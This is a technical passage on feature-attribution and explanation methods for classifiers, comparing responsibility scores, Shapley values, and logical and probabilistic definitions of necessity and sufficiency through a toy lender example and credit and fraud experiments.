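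Averaging over all subsets of links separates links that have equal responsibility. Bertossi reports a "causal effect" score of about 0.66 for the direct link, 0.22 for each link of the two-link route and 0.09 for each link of the longest route. This score equals the Banzhaf index, a relative of the Shapley value that gives every subset the same weight. The Shapley values are 7/12, 2/15 and 1/20, in the same order. Both averages reflect how many other links must be in place before a given link is useful, which responsibility does not measure. Responsibility is the right measure for an engineer who asks how many other links must fail before a given link becomes critical, which is two for every link in this example.

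### Features with many values: COUNTER and RESP

The lender's features are either present or absent. When a variable can take more than two values, whether something counts as a cause can depend on which values we allow. In another of Halpern's examples, company A dumps 100 kilograms of a pollutant into a river, company B dumps 60, and 80 would have been enough to kill the fish. Under the original definition, B is a cause if A could have dumped some intermediate amount, such as 50 kilograms, but not if A's only options were 0 and 100.

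Bertossi (2023) raises a different problem in *Attribution-Scores in Data Management and Explainable Machine Learning*. Plain responsibility depends on whether some value of a feature would change the decision, not on how many values would. Suppose a bank rejects an 18-year-old plumber who earns $70,000 and lives in Harlem. The classifier would have approved him at 25. It would also have approved him with an income of $80,000 and an address in Brooklyn, but neither change alone would have been enough. So age has responsibility 1 and income has responsibility 1/2. Age would still have responsibility 1 if 25 were the only age that led to approval.

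Bertossi, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Causality-based Explanation of Classification Outcomes*, therefore take an average over the values. Write L for the classifier's decision, coded as 1 for the class we want to explain, and e for the instance. Their COUNTER score for a feature F is

COUNTER(e, F) = L(e) − E[ L(e′) | e′ agrees with e on every feature except F ]

The COUNTER score of a feature F is the probability that the decision changes when we redraw F from the reference distribution and keep the other features fixed. For example, Alice is refused a loan, but the bank gave one to an earlier customer who was born in Luxembourg and otherwise had exactly her features. Being born in Luxembourg would have changed the decision, but it is a poor explanation because very few people are born there. COUNTER therefore gives place of birth a very small score.

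If no single change can alter the decision, every COUNTER score is 0. The RESP score handles this by first changing a set Γ of other features, called the contingency, in a way that leaves the decision as it was. It then measures how often redrawing F would change the decision:

RESP(e, F, Γ, w) = ( L(e′) − E[ L(e″) | e″ agrees with e′ on every feature except F ] ) / (1 + |Γ|)

Here e′ is the instance after we set the features in Γ to the values w. The procedure starts with an empty Γ, where RESP equals COUNTER. If the result is 0, it tries every Γ with one feature, then two, and so on, stopping at the first size that gives a score above 0. The feature's RESP score is the highest score found at that size.

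For the lender with equally likely inputs, redrawing the income removes it half the time, so its COUNTER and RESP scores are both 1/2. Collateral has a COUNTER score of 0. Once we take away the guarantor, redrawing the collateral leads to refusal half the time, and dividing by 2 for the one contingent change gives a RESP score of 1/4. The guarantor also gets 1/4, so each input's RESP score is half its degree of responsibility.

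The proportions hold only because each feature is equally common. Suppose that 90% of applicants have a steady income and half have collateral. Income then gets a RESP score of 1/10, while collateral stays at 1/4 and ranks first, even though the decision depends on income and not on collateral. The Luxembourg example gives a good reason to ignore rare alternatives, but the same averaging lowers the score of any requirement that nearly everyone meets. To find out what the decision depends on, a reader needs the size of the contingency as well as the score.

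RESP also has the weakness of the original definition of cause, because the contingency may use any values that preserve the decision. In the prisoner's case, A loaded a gun that B never fired. If we treat each of the three acts as equally likely to happen or not, A's act still gets a RESP score of 1/6, because we have to make B shoot and C refrain, which gives 1/2 divided by 3. Halpern's 2015 definition would give A's act no responsibility.

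### SHAP divided into levels

Bertossi and colleagues show exactly where the COUNTER score enters a Shapley value. They group a feature's marginal contributions by the number ℓ of other features already fixed at the instance's values, from none up to all n − 1. The level-ℓ part of the Shapley value is

[ ℓ! (n − ℓ − 1)! / n! ] · Σ [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ], summed over all S of size ℓ without i

and the whole value is the sum of the n levels. The lender has three.

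| Other features fixed | Steady income | Collateral | Guarantor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/8 | 1/24 | 1/24 |
| One | 1/6 | 1/24 | 1/24 |
| Both | 1/6 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 11/24 | 1/12 | 1/12 |

The top level has only one set, the set of all the other features, with weight 1/n. The feature's marginal contribution to this set is the output for the full instance minus the average output when only this feature varies, which is the COUNTER score. So the top level contributes COUNTER/n. For income, this is (1/2)/3 = 1/6, as in the table.

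The top level, which makes the comparison with the actual instance, therefore supplies 4/24 of the income's 11/24 and none of the collateral's 1/12. The collateral's share comes entirely from levels where the guarantor, the income or both are still unknown. In a model with 23 features, the top level would add only 1/23 of the COUNTER score to the Shapley value. RESP also uses levels beyond the top one, but only when COUNTER is 0, and then it takes the best contingency instead of an average.

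### RESP and SHAP on credit and fraud data

Bertossi and colleagues tested both scores on data from a public challenge by the credit-scoring company FICO. The data cover 10,459 people, each described by 23 numerical features, and the task is to predict whether a person will fall more than 90 days behind on a payment. The researchers divided each feature's range into buckets and trained a two-layer model on most of the data. In the first layer, ten small logistic regressions each estimate risk from a group of related features. In the second, another logistic regression combines the ten estimates. The model classified 1,020 of the 1,975 people in the test set as high risk, and the researchers explained those 1,020 decisions.

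The comparison included a third method, the FICO explanation, which other researchers had designed for this kind of model. It is unrelated to the credit score of the same name. The method uses the model's internal weights to find the two groups of features that add most to a person's risk, then lists up to two features from each.

The researchers used different reference distributions for the two scores, computing RESP as if the features were independent and SHAP from the observed records. Assuming independence makes exact SHAP intractable to compute, even for some very simple classifiers. RESP is useless on the observed records alone, because it needs records that match on every feature except one. With 30 features of ten values each and 10,000 records, a randomly chosen instance has less than one chance in a thousand of a nonzero RESP score, even if the contingency may change as many as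 eight features. Any difference between the RESP and SHAP results may therefore come from the distributions as much as from the scores themselves.

The three methods' rankings agreed only loosely. For each person, the researchers compared the top four features from each pair of methods by dividing the number of features the two lists share by the number that appear in either. Lists with one feature in common score 0.14, and lists with two in common score 0.33. This ratio averaged 0.276 for RESP and the FICO explanation, 0.263 for RESP and SHAP, and 0.213 for SHAP and the FICO explanation. RESP produced no explanation for 101 people because the researchers allowed at most one contingent change.

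The most striking disagreement was over the number of months since the last credit inquiry, excluding inquiries in the past week. RESP and the FICO explanation ranked this feature first more often than any other, while SHAP never did, because the feature contributed little at any level. High-risk and low-risk people were about equally common at each of its values, so knowing it alone hardly changed the average, and the bottom level was close to 0. At the higher levels, the person in question was usually the only one in the records who matched the features already fixed, so fixing this one too changed nothing. Bertossi and colleagues attribute the disagreement to using the observed records as the reference distribution, and conjecture that a richer distribution would remove it. If they are right, the disagreement is weak evidence about how causal scores compare with Shapley values.

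Agreement with the FICO explanation is only weak evidence that an explanation method is good. For one person, raising an external risk estimate from 61 to 81 would have reversed the decision, and RESP can detect this. The FICO explanation ranked two features about late payments higher, though changing either one alone would not have reversed the decision. It uses only the weights for the person's current values and doesn't account for how other values would affect the decision.

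Exact SHAP took 19.8 seconds per person on these data, and Kernel SHAP took 0.78 seconds. But their lists of the top four features had an average similarity of only 0.44, and for 58% of people the lists shared two features or fewer. The researchers attribute this difference to the approximation. Some of it may instead come from the value function, since Kernel SHAP typically uses the marginal version and their exact algorithm uses the conditional one.

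Another experiment compared RESP and SHAP on 846 card transactions that a logistic regression with 30 features had flagged as fraud. With 500 buckets per feature, the two scores shared one or two of their top four features for 84% of the transactions and none for 10.5%. RESP slowed down with more buckets, taking under 4 minutes for the whole set with 10 and about 11 hours with 500, though its most frequent top features stayed much the same. SHAP ran faster with more buckets. It did not finish within a day with 100, took over 16 hours with 500, and needed only 17 minutes with 8,000. With 8,000 buckets, however, fixing a single feature left so few transactions to average over that SHAP's top rankings were spread far more evenly across the features.

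## Definitions of necessity and sufficiency

The applicant's collateral was part of an actual cause of her approval, but it was not a but-for cause. Its necessity ranges from 0 to 1, depending on the measure. Its sufficiency also varies by measure, but less.

### Abductive and contrastive explanations

The strictest definitions come from logic. Write e for the instance and L(x) for the decision on an input x. Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, call a set of features S a weak abductive explanation if

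L(x) = L(e) for every input x that agrees with e on S

An abductive explanation is a weak one that stops guaranteeing the decision if we drop any of its features. A weak contrastive explanation is a set S such that

L(x) ≠ L(e) for at least one input x that agrees with e on every feature outside S

and a contrastive explanation is, again, a weak one with no feature to spare.

For the lender's applicant, a steady income (1) and collateral (2) together guarantee approval, and so do a steady income and a guarantor (3), so the abductive explanations are {1,2} and {1,3}. The contrastive explanations are {1} and {2,3}, because the lender would refuse her if she had no steady income, or if she had neither collateral nor a guarantor. The contrastive explanations are also the two actual causes of the approval, which is always the case when the inputs don't affect one another.

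Some researchers call abductive explanations "sufficient reasons" and contrastive ones "necessary reasons". The name "necessary reason" suits {1} but can mislead for {2,3}, since the applicant has to keep only one of the two securities and neither is necessary by itself.

Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, proved that the families of abductive and contrastive explanations determine each other. The abductive explanations are exactly the minimal sets that share a member with every contrastive explanation, and vice versa.

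Fixing the features in a set S guarantees the decision exactly when S contains at least one feature from every contrastive explanation. If S shares no feature with some contrastive explanation, we can change the features in that explanation while holding S fixed, and the decision can change. Conversely, if the decision can change while S is fixed, then the features outside S include a contrastive explanation that shares no feature with S. For the lender, S must include a feature from both {1} and {2,3}, meaning the income and at least one security, so the minimal sets are again {1,2} and {1,3}.

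The theorem builds on Raymond Reiter's 1980s work on fault diagnosis. Given the lender's rule, the statements "she has an income", "she has collateral", "she has a guarantor" and "the lender refuses her" cannot all be true. A minimal group of feature statements that still contradicts the refusal is an abductive explanation. A minimal group of feature statements whose removal ends the contradiction is a contrastive explanation.

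It follows that a feature belongs to some abductive explanation exactly when it belongs to some contrastive one, as *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) sets out. We call such a feature relevant. All three of the applicant's features are relevant to her approval. For somebody with both securities but no income, however, the missing income alone guarantees refusal. The only explanation of either kind is then {1}, so both securities are irrelevant.

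If a contrastive explanation has a single member, such as {1}, every abductive explanation must contain that member. The but-for causes, which are the features that can change the decision alone, are therefore exactly the features that any set must include to guarantee the decision.

Knowing which features are relevant is not enough to choose which explanation to show. *ExplAIner* (2026), a paper on a query language for explanations, gives an instance with four features whose abductive explanations are {1,2} and {1,3,4}. We cannot remove a feature from either, but only {1,2} is a minimum abductive explanation, meaning one with the fewest features. With real data, there can be many more explanations to choose from. The 2020 paper by Ignatiev and colleagues lists every explanation for a boosted-tree model's decisions on 1,000 applicants in a German credit data set. Each decision had on average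 59 abductive and 67 contrastive explanations. The features that one explanation omits may still have mattered, as with a single counterfactual example.

A contrastive explanation is also weaker than an applicant might think, because it requires only that at least one change to the listed features would alter the decision. Ignatiev and colleagues (2026) therefore add a statement of what must stay the same. Consider an applicant with an income but no security, whom the lender refuses. One contrastive explanation is {2}, her lack of collateral. From the extended version, she learns that collateral will get her the loan if she keeps her income, whether or not she finds a guarantor. To construct it, the researchers first find a contrastive explanation and an input that shows the change. They then find an abductive explanation of the new decision that includes the changed features. Its other members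 are the features she must keep. This partly solves the problem of using counterfactual examples as advice, since she now knows that the guarantee no longer holds if she loses her income.

### Pearl's probabilities of causation

Logical definitions have no degrees, so they treat a feature that matters to nearly everyone the same as one that matters to almost nobody. Judea Pearl's probabilities of causation supply degrees. Let X be a possible cause and Y an outcome, each either true or false. *Probabilities of Causation* (2013) defines the probability of necessity as

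PN = P( Y would be false if we set X to false | X is true and Y is true )

Epidemiologists use the probability of necessity to measure how likely it is that an exposure was responsible for a patient's disease, given that the patient had both. Lawsuits over responsibility often depend on the same counterfactual.

The probability of sufficiency starts from cases that lack both the cause and the outcome:

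PS = P( Y would be true if we set X to true | X is false and Y is false )

With all eight inputs equally likely, two kinds of approved applicant have collateral: those who also have a guarantor and those who don't. Taking away the collateral changes the decision only for those without a guarantor, so collateral has a PN of 1/2. Three kinds of refused applicant lack collateral. Giving them collateral changes the decision only for the kind with an income, so collateral has a PS of 1/3. For income, PN is 1 and PS is 3/4.

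A third quantity, PNS, is the probability that the outcome would occur with the cause and would not occur without it. It combines the other two:

PNS = P(X and Y both true) · PN + P(X and Y both false) · PS

For collateral, this is (1/4)(1/2) + (3/8)(1/3) = 1/4, which is the share of all applicants whose decision depends on collateral (those with an income and no guarantor).

For real people, data often can't determine these probabilities exactly. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) recounts how Tian and Pearl used linear programming to find the tightest bounds that experimental and observational data allow. The paper then narrows those bounds using partial knowledge of the causal structure. The lender's values are exact because we can run a classifier on both versions of any input.

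Unlike the definition of an actual cause, Pearl's PN does not let us hold intermediate steps fixed. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an imaginary bank that rejects all women and checks only men's credit. Alice has bad credit, but the bank rejects her without checking it. If all four combinations of gender and credit are equally likely, being a woman and having bad credit each have a PN of 1/2 for rejection. Halpern's definition counts only her gender as a cause, because we can hold fixed the fact that she never failed a credit check. The difference disappears for a classifier whose internal steps we ignore, as we do with the lender.

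### Converse and inverse

Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021), in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, trace part of the confusion to an equivalence that holds in logic but not in probability. We can write "x is necessary for y" as "if y, then x" (the converse of "if x, then y") or as "if not x, then not y" (the inverse). These are logically equivalent, but their probabilistic versions, P(x | y) and P(not y | not x), can differ. For example, if x is having collateral and y is being approved, P(x | y) is 2/3 because two thirds of approved applicants have collateral, while P(not y | not x) is 3/4 because the lender refuses three quarters of applicants who lack it.

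Watson and colleagues build their measures on the converse. A factor c is any condition that an input may or may not meet, and the context is a probability distribution over inputs. For an outcome y,

PS(c, y) = P( outcome is y | c holds )

PN(c, y) = P( c holds | outcome is y )

If the context is all eight inputs and the factor is having collateral, then PS is 1/2 and PN is 2/3. If we predicted approvals from collateral alone, PS would be the precision (the share of predicted approvals that were correct) and PN would be the recall (the share of actual approvals that we predicted).

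In this scheme, Pearl's necessity is the sufficiency of the factor's absence for the opposite outcome. We take approved applicants with collateral as the context, remove the collateral, and calculate the fraction refused, which is again 1/2. Watson and colleagues point out that Pearl has no counterpart to their own PN, and they regard this as a limit on what his definitions can express.

Recall is most useful for sets of factors. Watson and colleagues choose a threshold for PS, find the minimal factors that reach it, and report the share of positive outcomes that they cover together. With a threshold of 1, the lender's minimal factors are "income and collateral" and "income and guarantor". Each covers two thirds of approvals and together they cover all of them, so nobody gets a loan without one of these pairs. If we lower the threshold to 3/4, income alone replaces both pairs.

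For a single feature, though, recall can be high without any causal connection. Suppose the application form also asks whether the applicant prefers email to letters, half of the applicants do, and the lender ignores the answer. Half of the approved applicants then prefer email, so this preference has a PN of 1/2. If 90% of applicants preferred email, its PN would be 0.9. To interpret P(x | y), we therefore have to compare it with how common x is among all applicants. Pearl's PN avoids this problem because it is 0 in both cases.

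### Halpern's explanations and their goodness

Halpern's definition of an explanation combines necessity and sufficiency, and it applies relative to a set K of contexts, which for the lender are some or all of the eight inputs. As Chockler and Halpern present it, a set of feature values explains an outcome relative to K if it meets these conditions:

- **Necessity.** In every context in K where the values and the outcome both occur, at least one of the values is part of an actual cause of the outcome.
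- **Sufficiency.** In every context in K, setting the features to these values produces the outcome.
- **Minimality.** No smaller set taken from these values meets the necessity and sufficiency conditions.
- **Possibility.** The values and the outcome occur together in at least one context in K.

Chockler and Halpern prove that the sufficiency condition implies the necessity condition for a classifier whose features don't affect one another and can take any combination of values, as long as some input gets a different decision. If K contains every input, Halpern's explanations are therefore the same sets as the abductive explanations. The definitions differ when K is smaller, when the features affect one another, or when we accept less than certainty.

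Few realistic models have short explanations that hold in every context, so Halpern also defines a partial explanation with goodness (α, β). α is a lower bound on the probability that the necessity condition holds, among contexts where the features have the given values and the outcome occurs. β is a lower bound on the probability that setting the features to these values produces the outcome. Below, we use the α or β of a feature to mean the highest bound that holds.

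Collateral has an α of 1. If an approved applicant has collateral but no guarantor, collateral is a cause by itself. If she has both, collateral is part of the cause {collateral, guarantor}. Its β is only 1/2, because half of all applicants have no income and would not be approved even with collateral.

Mothilal, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, adapted this scheme to compare explanation methods. Their toy classifier returns 1 when 0.4x1 + 0.1x2 + 0.1x3 is at least 0.5, which is the lender's rule in another form. They define the two measures as

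α = P( the feature values are a cause of the outcome | the values and the outcome occur )

β = P( outcome | we set the features to these values )

The α formula requires the values, or some of them, to be a complete cause, whereas Halpern accepts part of a complete cause. When Mothilal and colleagues link α to counterfactual examples, they also count only but-for causes. With this restriction, α averaged over approved applicants with collateral is 1/2, the same as Pearl's PN. Their working formula also holds the other features at the instance's values, so α is the share of changes to the feature that would alter this decision. That share is 0 for our applicant's collateral.

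### Why the same collateral gets four answers

The table gives the values when all eight inputs are equally likely. The guarantor has the same values as the collateral. The last column is for the email preference, which half of the applicants have and the lender ignores.

| Measure | Steady income | Collateral | Email preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Necessity: but-for test on this applicant | 1 | 0 | 0 |
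| Necessity: Pearl's PN | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Necessity: Watson and colleagues' PN | 1 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Necessity: Halpern's α | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Sufficiency: guarantees approval alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sufficiency: Pearl's PS | 3/4 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Sufficiency: Watson and colleagues' PS | 3/4 | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| Sufficiency: Halpern's β | 3/4 | 1/2 | 3/8 |

All four necessity measures give the same result for income because the lender requires it in every case. Their results for collateral differ because it has a substitute, which each measure handles differently.

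If the applicant wants to know whether she can withdraw her collateral and keep the loan, the right score for the collateral is 0, because she can keep the loan with her guarantor alone. The number of other people who lack a guarantor is irrelevant to her question.

Pearl's probability of necessity, 1/2, is useful to a lender who is considering whether to stop accepting collateral. It means that half of the approved applicants with collateral would lose their loans. The lender can't learn this from our applicant's case alone, because it depends on how many of these applicants also have a guarantor.

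Watson and colleagues' value of 2/3 is the share of loan approvals that an explanation based on collateral would cover. The other third involve no collateral, so the analyst needs another explanation for them. The value does not measure what would happen if an applicant's collateral were removed.

Halpern's α of 1 means that whenever an applicant with collateral is approved, some minimal change that includes the collateral, and possibly the guarantor too, leads to a refusal. Somebody checking whether the lender takes collateral into account needs to know this, because the but-for test on our applicant would wrongly suggest that the lender ignores it.

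A different score on one measure doesn't make the score on another wrong, and we can't compare scores across measures. For example, the email preference, which the lender ignores, scores 1/2 on Watson and colleagues' PN, the same as collateral scores on Pearl's PN.

The sufficiency rows can mislead in a similar way. A feature the lender ignores still has a β of 3/8, because the lender approves three eighths of all applicants. Chockler and Halpern construct a more extreme case with an image of 2n + 1 pixels, where fixing the first pixel at 0 yields the label 0 with probability 0.9. That pixel makes a difference only if none of the others is 0, which is extremely unlikely when n is large, so almost all of its apparent sufficiency comes from how common the label is.

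### Three voters

Chockler and Halpern object that the simplified definition rejects good explanations. Three people, A, B and C, can each vote for a candidate or abstain, and one vote is enough to win. All three vote. "A voted for the candidate" seems an adequate explanation of the victory. It is an explanation under Halpern's definition because A's vote guarantees the win in every context and, whenever A votes, is part of an actual cause, which consists of all the votes cast.

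The simplified definition requires that, in every context where A votes and the candidate wins, some subset of the explanation is a complete cause. When all three vote, the only complete cause is the set of all three votes. This rules out "A voted" and "A and B voted", leaving "A, B and C all voted" as the only explanation, even though any one of the votes was enough. If we relax the requirement to a probability and treat all combinations of votes as equally likely, A's vote gets an α of 1/4, because B and C both abstain in a quarter of cases.

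A classifier might likewise recognise a cat in an image from its ears and nose, its tail and hind paws, or its front paws and fur. Each group is an acceptable explanation of the label "cat", but under the simplified definition, only all of them together count as one. Chockler and Halpern add that most existing image tools return a single group, which agrees with Halpern's definition.

The objection holds against the but-for version but is weaker against Mothilal and colleagues' general definition of a cause, which, like Halpern and Pearl's original one, lets us change the other features. We can then suppose that B and C abstained, which makes A's vote a cause by itself, so "A voted" meets the condition. Chockler and Halpern call this permissiveness an apparent oversight, and it does bring back the original definition's problem with the loaded gun that nobody fired.

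Chockler and Halpern prove that, for an image classifier, any explanation that meets their simplified but-for conditions with goodness (α, β) is also a partial explanation in Halpern's sense, with at least that goodness. The but-for α is therefore a lower bound on Halpern's α. A high value establishes necessity in Halpern's sense, but a low one, like the 1/2 for collateral, may mean only that the feature has a substitute.

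### Explaining "no tumour"

When a program finds a brain tumour in an image, it can point to it, but when it outputs "no tumour", there is no obvious way to rank pixels by importance, since a tumour could have been anywhere. Chockler and Halpern argue that Halpern's definition covers this case without any change. Sufficiency means that fixing certain pixels makes "no tumour" very likely whatever the rest of the image contains. Necessity means that at least one of those pixels belongs to a minimal set whose change would produce the label "tumour".

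Rare events complicate these definitions. Fewer than 1% of people develop a brain tumour in their lifetime, so in a typical population nearly every scan gets the label "no tumour". Suppose the proposed explanation is the healthy value of one pixel that forms part of a tumour in some other patient's scan. Almost all images with that value get the label "no tumour", so β is high. Changing the pixel together with enough others usually produces "tumour", so α is high too. These values make the single pixel an excellent explanation under the definitions, but no doctor would accept it.

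Chockler and Halpern keep the definition but change the probabilities. They take the contexts from patients whom doctors already suspect of having a tumour, among whom tumours are much more common, and require α and β to be very close to 1. An explanation then has to include pixels from all the most likely tumour sites, with values that rule out a tumour at each. Similarly, an abductive explanation of a refusal by our lender has to guarantee the refusal, so if it leaves out income, it has to rule out both forms of security.

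They also suggest ways to shorten explanations. A smaller β would limit the explanation to the most suspicious regions. Restricting K to images in which every other region is blank would also shorten it. If doctors know the smallest size a tumour can have, a net of healthy pixels spaced more closely than that is enough to exclude one. Radiologists do something similar when they show a colleague the most suspicious spot and explain why it is harmless.

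This seems a reasonable account of what an expert does, but the result depends heavily on the choice of contexts. With the same scan, classifier and definition, the explanation can be either a single meaningless pixel or a survey of every likely site. Lowering β is a shortcut, but if 70% of suspected patients get the label "no tumour", a threshold below 0.7 excludes very little, and a single pixel may pass again.

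### What the definitions cost to compute

To confirm that some feature values guarantee a decision, we have to check that every input with those values gets the same class. For the lender, we can do this by checking the eight rows of its truth table. *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) notes that, for classifiers given as truth tables, finding explanations or checking relevance takes time polynomial in the size of the table. However, the table doubles in size with every additional yes-or-no feature.

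For larger models, researchers translate the classifier into logical or numerical constraints and use a solver to search for a counterexample. To find an abductive explanation, they start with all the features and try dropping each in turn, keeping a feature only if the guarantee fails without it. This takes one solver call per feature, though each call can be slow.

Ignatiev and colleagues (2026) timed this approach on 3,755 predictions from 21 data sets with between 7 and 60 features. For boosted tree models, abductive explanations took an average of 1.5 seconds on a laptop and contrastive ones took 0.8 seconds. Every run finished within the five-minute limit. Contrastive explanations were also shorter, with an average of 2 features compared with 9 for abductive ones.

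Requiring the closest counterfactual examples, an idea similar to Lewis's closest possible worlds, made the task require much more computation. The researchers had to list every input that changed the decision while altering the fewest features, and 428 of the 3,755 runs hit the time limit. Among the runs that finished, one prediction had 17,697 such inputs.

They also tested neural networks. Computing a contrastive explanation and the features that must stay fixed took well under a second on average. The networks were tiny, with at most 1,121 parameters, so the result doesn't show that the method would work on a large one. Abductive explanations averaged about 20 features, in data sets that averaged 27. An explanation that long is correct, but the applicant mostly learns from it that nearly everything on the form mattered.

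Finding an explanation with the fewest features is harder than finding one from which no feature can be removed. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) collects the known results. For a decision tree, fast algorithms can find an abductive explanation from which no feature can be removed, but finding the smallest one is NP-hard. The smallest contrastive explanation is easy to find for a tree but NP-hard to find for a neural network. Finding the smallest abductive explanation of a network's decision is harder still.

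Requiring the decision to hold with a probability of, say, 90% instead of always may give shorter explanations, but it doesn't make them easier to compute. Even for a decision tree with independent features, it becomes NP-hard to find a set of features that reaches the threshold and has no smaller subset that also reaches it.

Fixing more features can make a decision less certain, although it cannot undo an absolute guarantee. For example, the lender refuses an applicant who has an income but no security. The probability of refusal is 5/8 if we fix none of her features, but it falls to 1/4 if we fix her income at its actual value, because having an income favours approval. As a result, a program that removes features one at a time may stop too early, at a set from which it can remove several features together but no single one.

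Bassan and colleagues prove that this obstacle does not arise for global explanations, which average the probability over all inputs. Fixing another feature never lowers that average, and fast algorithms exist even for neural networks if the distribution is a fixed data set. These results don't help an applicant who wants to understand her own refusal, since a set of features can be sufficient for most people but not for her.

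Other definitions require searching many sets of features. Watson and colleagues go through all subsets to be sure of finding every minimal factor. This limits how many features they can handle, which they regard as an advantage because people can't use explanations with dozens of parts. They recommend first grouping raw inputs into a few meaningful units, such as the sender and subject line of an email in their spam example.

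Finding actual causes in a model with intermediate steps also requires searching over which variables to hold fixed. In a test by Urbaniak and colleagues, an exact search exceeded its 60-minute limit at 17 variables. They also tested a method that samples possible causes and variables to hold fixed, then averages the results instead of looking for a single combination that works. This method handled between about 73 and 145 variables in the same time, and still identified the correct causes 85% of the time with 89 variables. However, sampling can miss a dependence that appears only under a rare combination.

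Chockler and Halpern accept that exact explanations are infeasible to compute for all but very small images. They do not see this complexity as a practical obstacle, because they expect existing approximations to come very close except on convoluted inputs. This may well be right for images, where a slightly oversized patch of pixels does little harm. It is less reassuring for a refused loan, where one wrongly included feature could lead the applicant to change something that makes no difference.

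## What a Shapley value reveals about necessity and sufficiency

Two hypothetical lenders ignore income. The lenient lender approves anyone with collateral or a guarantor, and the strict lender approves only applicants with both. An applicant with both gets a loan from either lender. At the lenient lender, each feature is sufficient for approval but neither is necessary, since she could withdraw one and keep the loan. The strict lender requires both, so each feature is necessary but neither is sufficient.

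Against a baseline applicant who has neither feature, her Shapley values are the same at both lenders: 1/2 for collateral and 1/2 for the guarantor. At the lenient lender, the feature added first gets all the credit because it secures the loan alone. At the strict lender, the feature added second gets all the credit because the loan requires both. Each feature is added first in one of the two orders and second in the other, so its average credit is 1/2 at both lenders.

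The same thing happens with more features. Every game v has a dual, in which the worth of a coalition S is v(N) − v(N∖S), the amount the full set would lose without S. What a feature adds to S in the dual is what it adds in the original game to the other features outside S. Shapley's formula gives a coalition of s other features the same weight as one of n − 1 − s, so a game and its dual have the same Shapley values. The dual of our three-feature lender's rule, x1 AND (x2 OR x3), is x1 OR (x2 AND x3). If the baseline is an applicant who has nothing, the Shapley values under both rules are 2/3 for income and 1/6 for each security. But income is necessary but not sufficient under the original rule, and sufficient but not necessary under its dual.

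The values do differ if all inputs are equally likely, with each feature getting 1/8 at the lenient lender and 3/8 at the strict one. But this difference reflects how likely approval was before the features were known. The lenient lender approves three quarters of all applicants, which leaves 1/4 to divide between the features, while the strict lender approves one quarter, which leaves 3/4.

A low value therefore doesn't mean that the applicant would have been approved without the feature. Suppose that about 87% of the strict lender's applicants have collateral and about 87% have a guarantor, independently of each other. This lender then also approves three quarters of its applicants, and each feature's Shapley value falls to 1/8. The SHAP explanations for the two lenders are now identical, with an average output of 3/4, an actual output of 1 and a Shapley value of 1/8 for each feature. Yet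 if the applicant withdrew her guarantor, the strict lender would reject her while the other would still approve her.

### A gain in sufficiency, or in necessity

Watson and colleagues prove that the value function measures sufficiency. The average of a decision coded as 1 or 0 is the probability of a 1. So when the instance's own decision is 1, v(S) is the probability that the decision stays 1 when we fix only the features in S. This is how Watson and colleagues define the probability of sufficiency of the values in S. The proof covers both the marginal and conditional value functions.

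A Shapley value is therefore the average amount by which fixing a feature raises the sufficiency of whatever we have already fixed. (For a refused applicant, we have to code refusal as 1. Otherwise v(S) is the probability of the opposite decision, and every credit changes sign.)

Watson and colleagues describe counterfactual examples in similar terms, as the smallest changes that are sufficient for the opposite decision with at least a chosen probability. They consider sets of sufficient features more informative than Shapley values, which summarise the same probabilities only indirectly.

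Shapley values can correctly be read as measuring sufficiency, but they can equally be read as measuring necessity. Let n(S) = 1 − v(N∖S), the probability that the decision changes if we redraw the features in S and hold the others fixed. This is the dual game again, so it has the same Shapley values. Income's 11/24 is therefore both the average amount by which fixing income raises the probability of approval and the average amount by which redrawing it lowers that probability. The theorem is right, but calling Shapley values a measure of sufficiency is a little misleading.

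We can recover some of the lost information by looking at when a feature makes its contribution. *TreeGrad-Ranker*, a paper on ranking features in decision trees, gives a formula for the semivalues, a family of weighted averages that includes the Shapley value. In *TreeGrad-Ranker* (2026), the weight on a coalition of s other features, out of n features in all, is

∫ tˢ (1 − t)ⁿ⁻¹⁻ˢ dμ(t), with t running from 0 to 1

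We can read the formula as fixing each of the other features independently with probability t, then measuring what our feature adds. The distribution μ sets the weight of each t. If all the weight is on t = 0, we get the gain from fixing the feature alone. If it is all on t = 1, we get the loss from redrawing the feature while the others stay fixed, which is the COUNTER score. The Banzhaf index puts all the weight on t = 1/2, and the Shapley value weights all values of t equally.

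The table shows what a feature adds on average for three values of t. The baseline for the strict and lenient lenders is the applicant with none of the features, while the three-feature lender's inputs are all equally likely.

| Feature | t = 0 | t = 1/2 | t = 1 | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient lender, either feature | 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Strict lender, either feature | 0 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
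| Three-feature lender, income | 3/8 | 15/32 | 1/2 | 11/24 |
| Three-feature lender, collateral | 1/8 | 3/32 | 0 | 1/12 |

At the lenient lender, the contribution falls steadily from 1 to 0 as we fix more of the other features, and at the strict lender it rises from 0 to 1. The Shapley values, which average these contributions, are equal, and so are the Banzhaf indices, so neither measure distinguishes the two lenders. Reporting the contribution with none of the other features fixed and with all of them fixed would show the difference.

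In *Explaining by Removing* (2020), Covert, Lundberg and Lee describe many explanation methods as different summaries of one game. Some add a single feature, some remove a single feature, and others compute Shapley values. They argue that the Shapley value gives the most complete explanation, partly because of its axioms. It is complete in that every coalition can affect it. But someone who wants to know whether a feature was necessary or sufficient would learn more from the two simpler summaries.

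### Whether SHAP estimates β

Mothilal and colleagues make a stronger claim than Watson and colleagues. They say that counterfactual explanations reflect necessity (α) and SHAP reflects sufficiency (β). In their account, the goal of estimating Shapley values "corresponds to" β, with an additional term for comparison with the base value (the average output).

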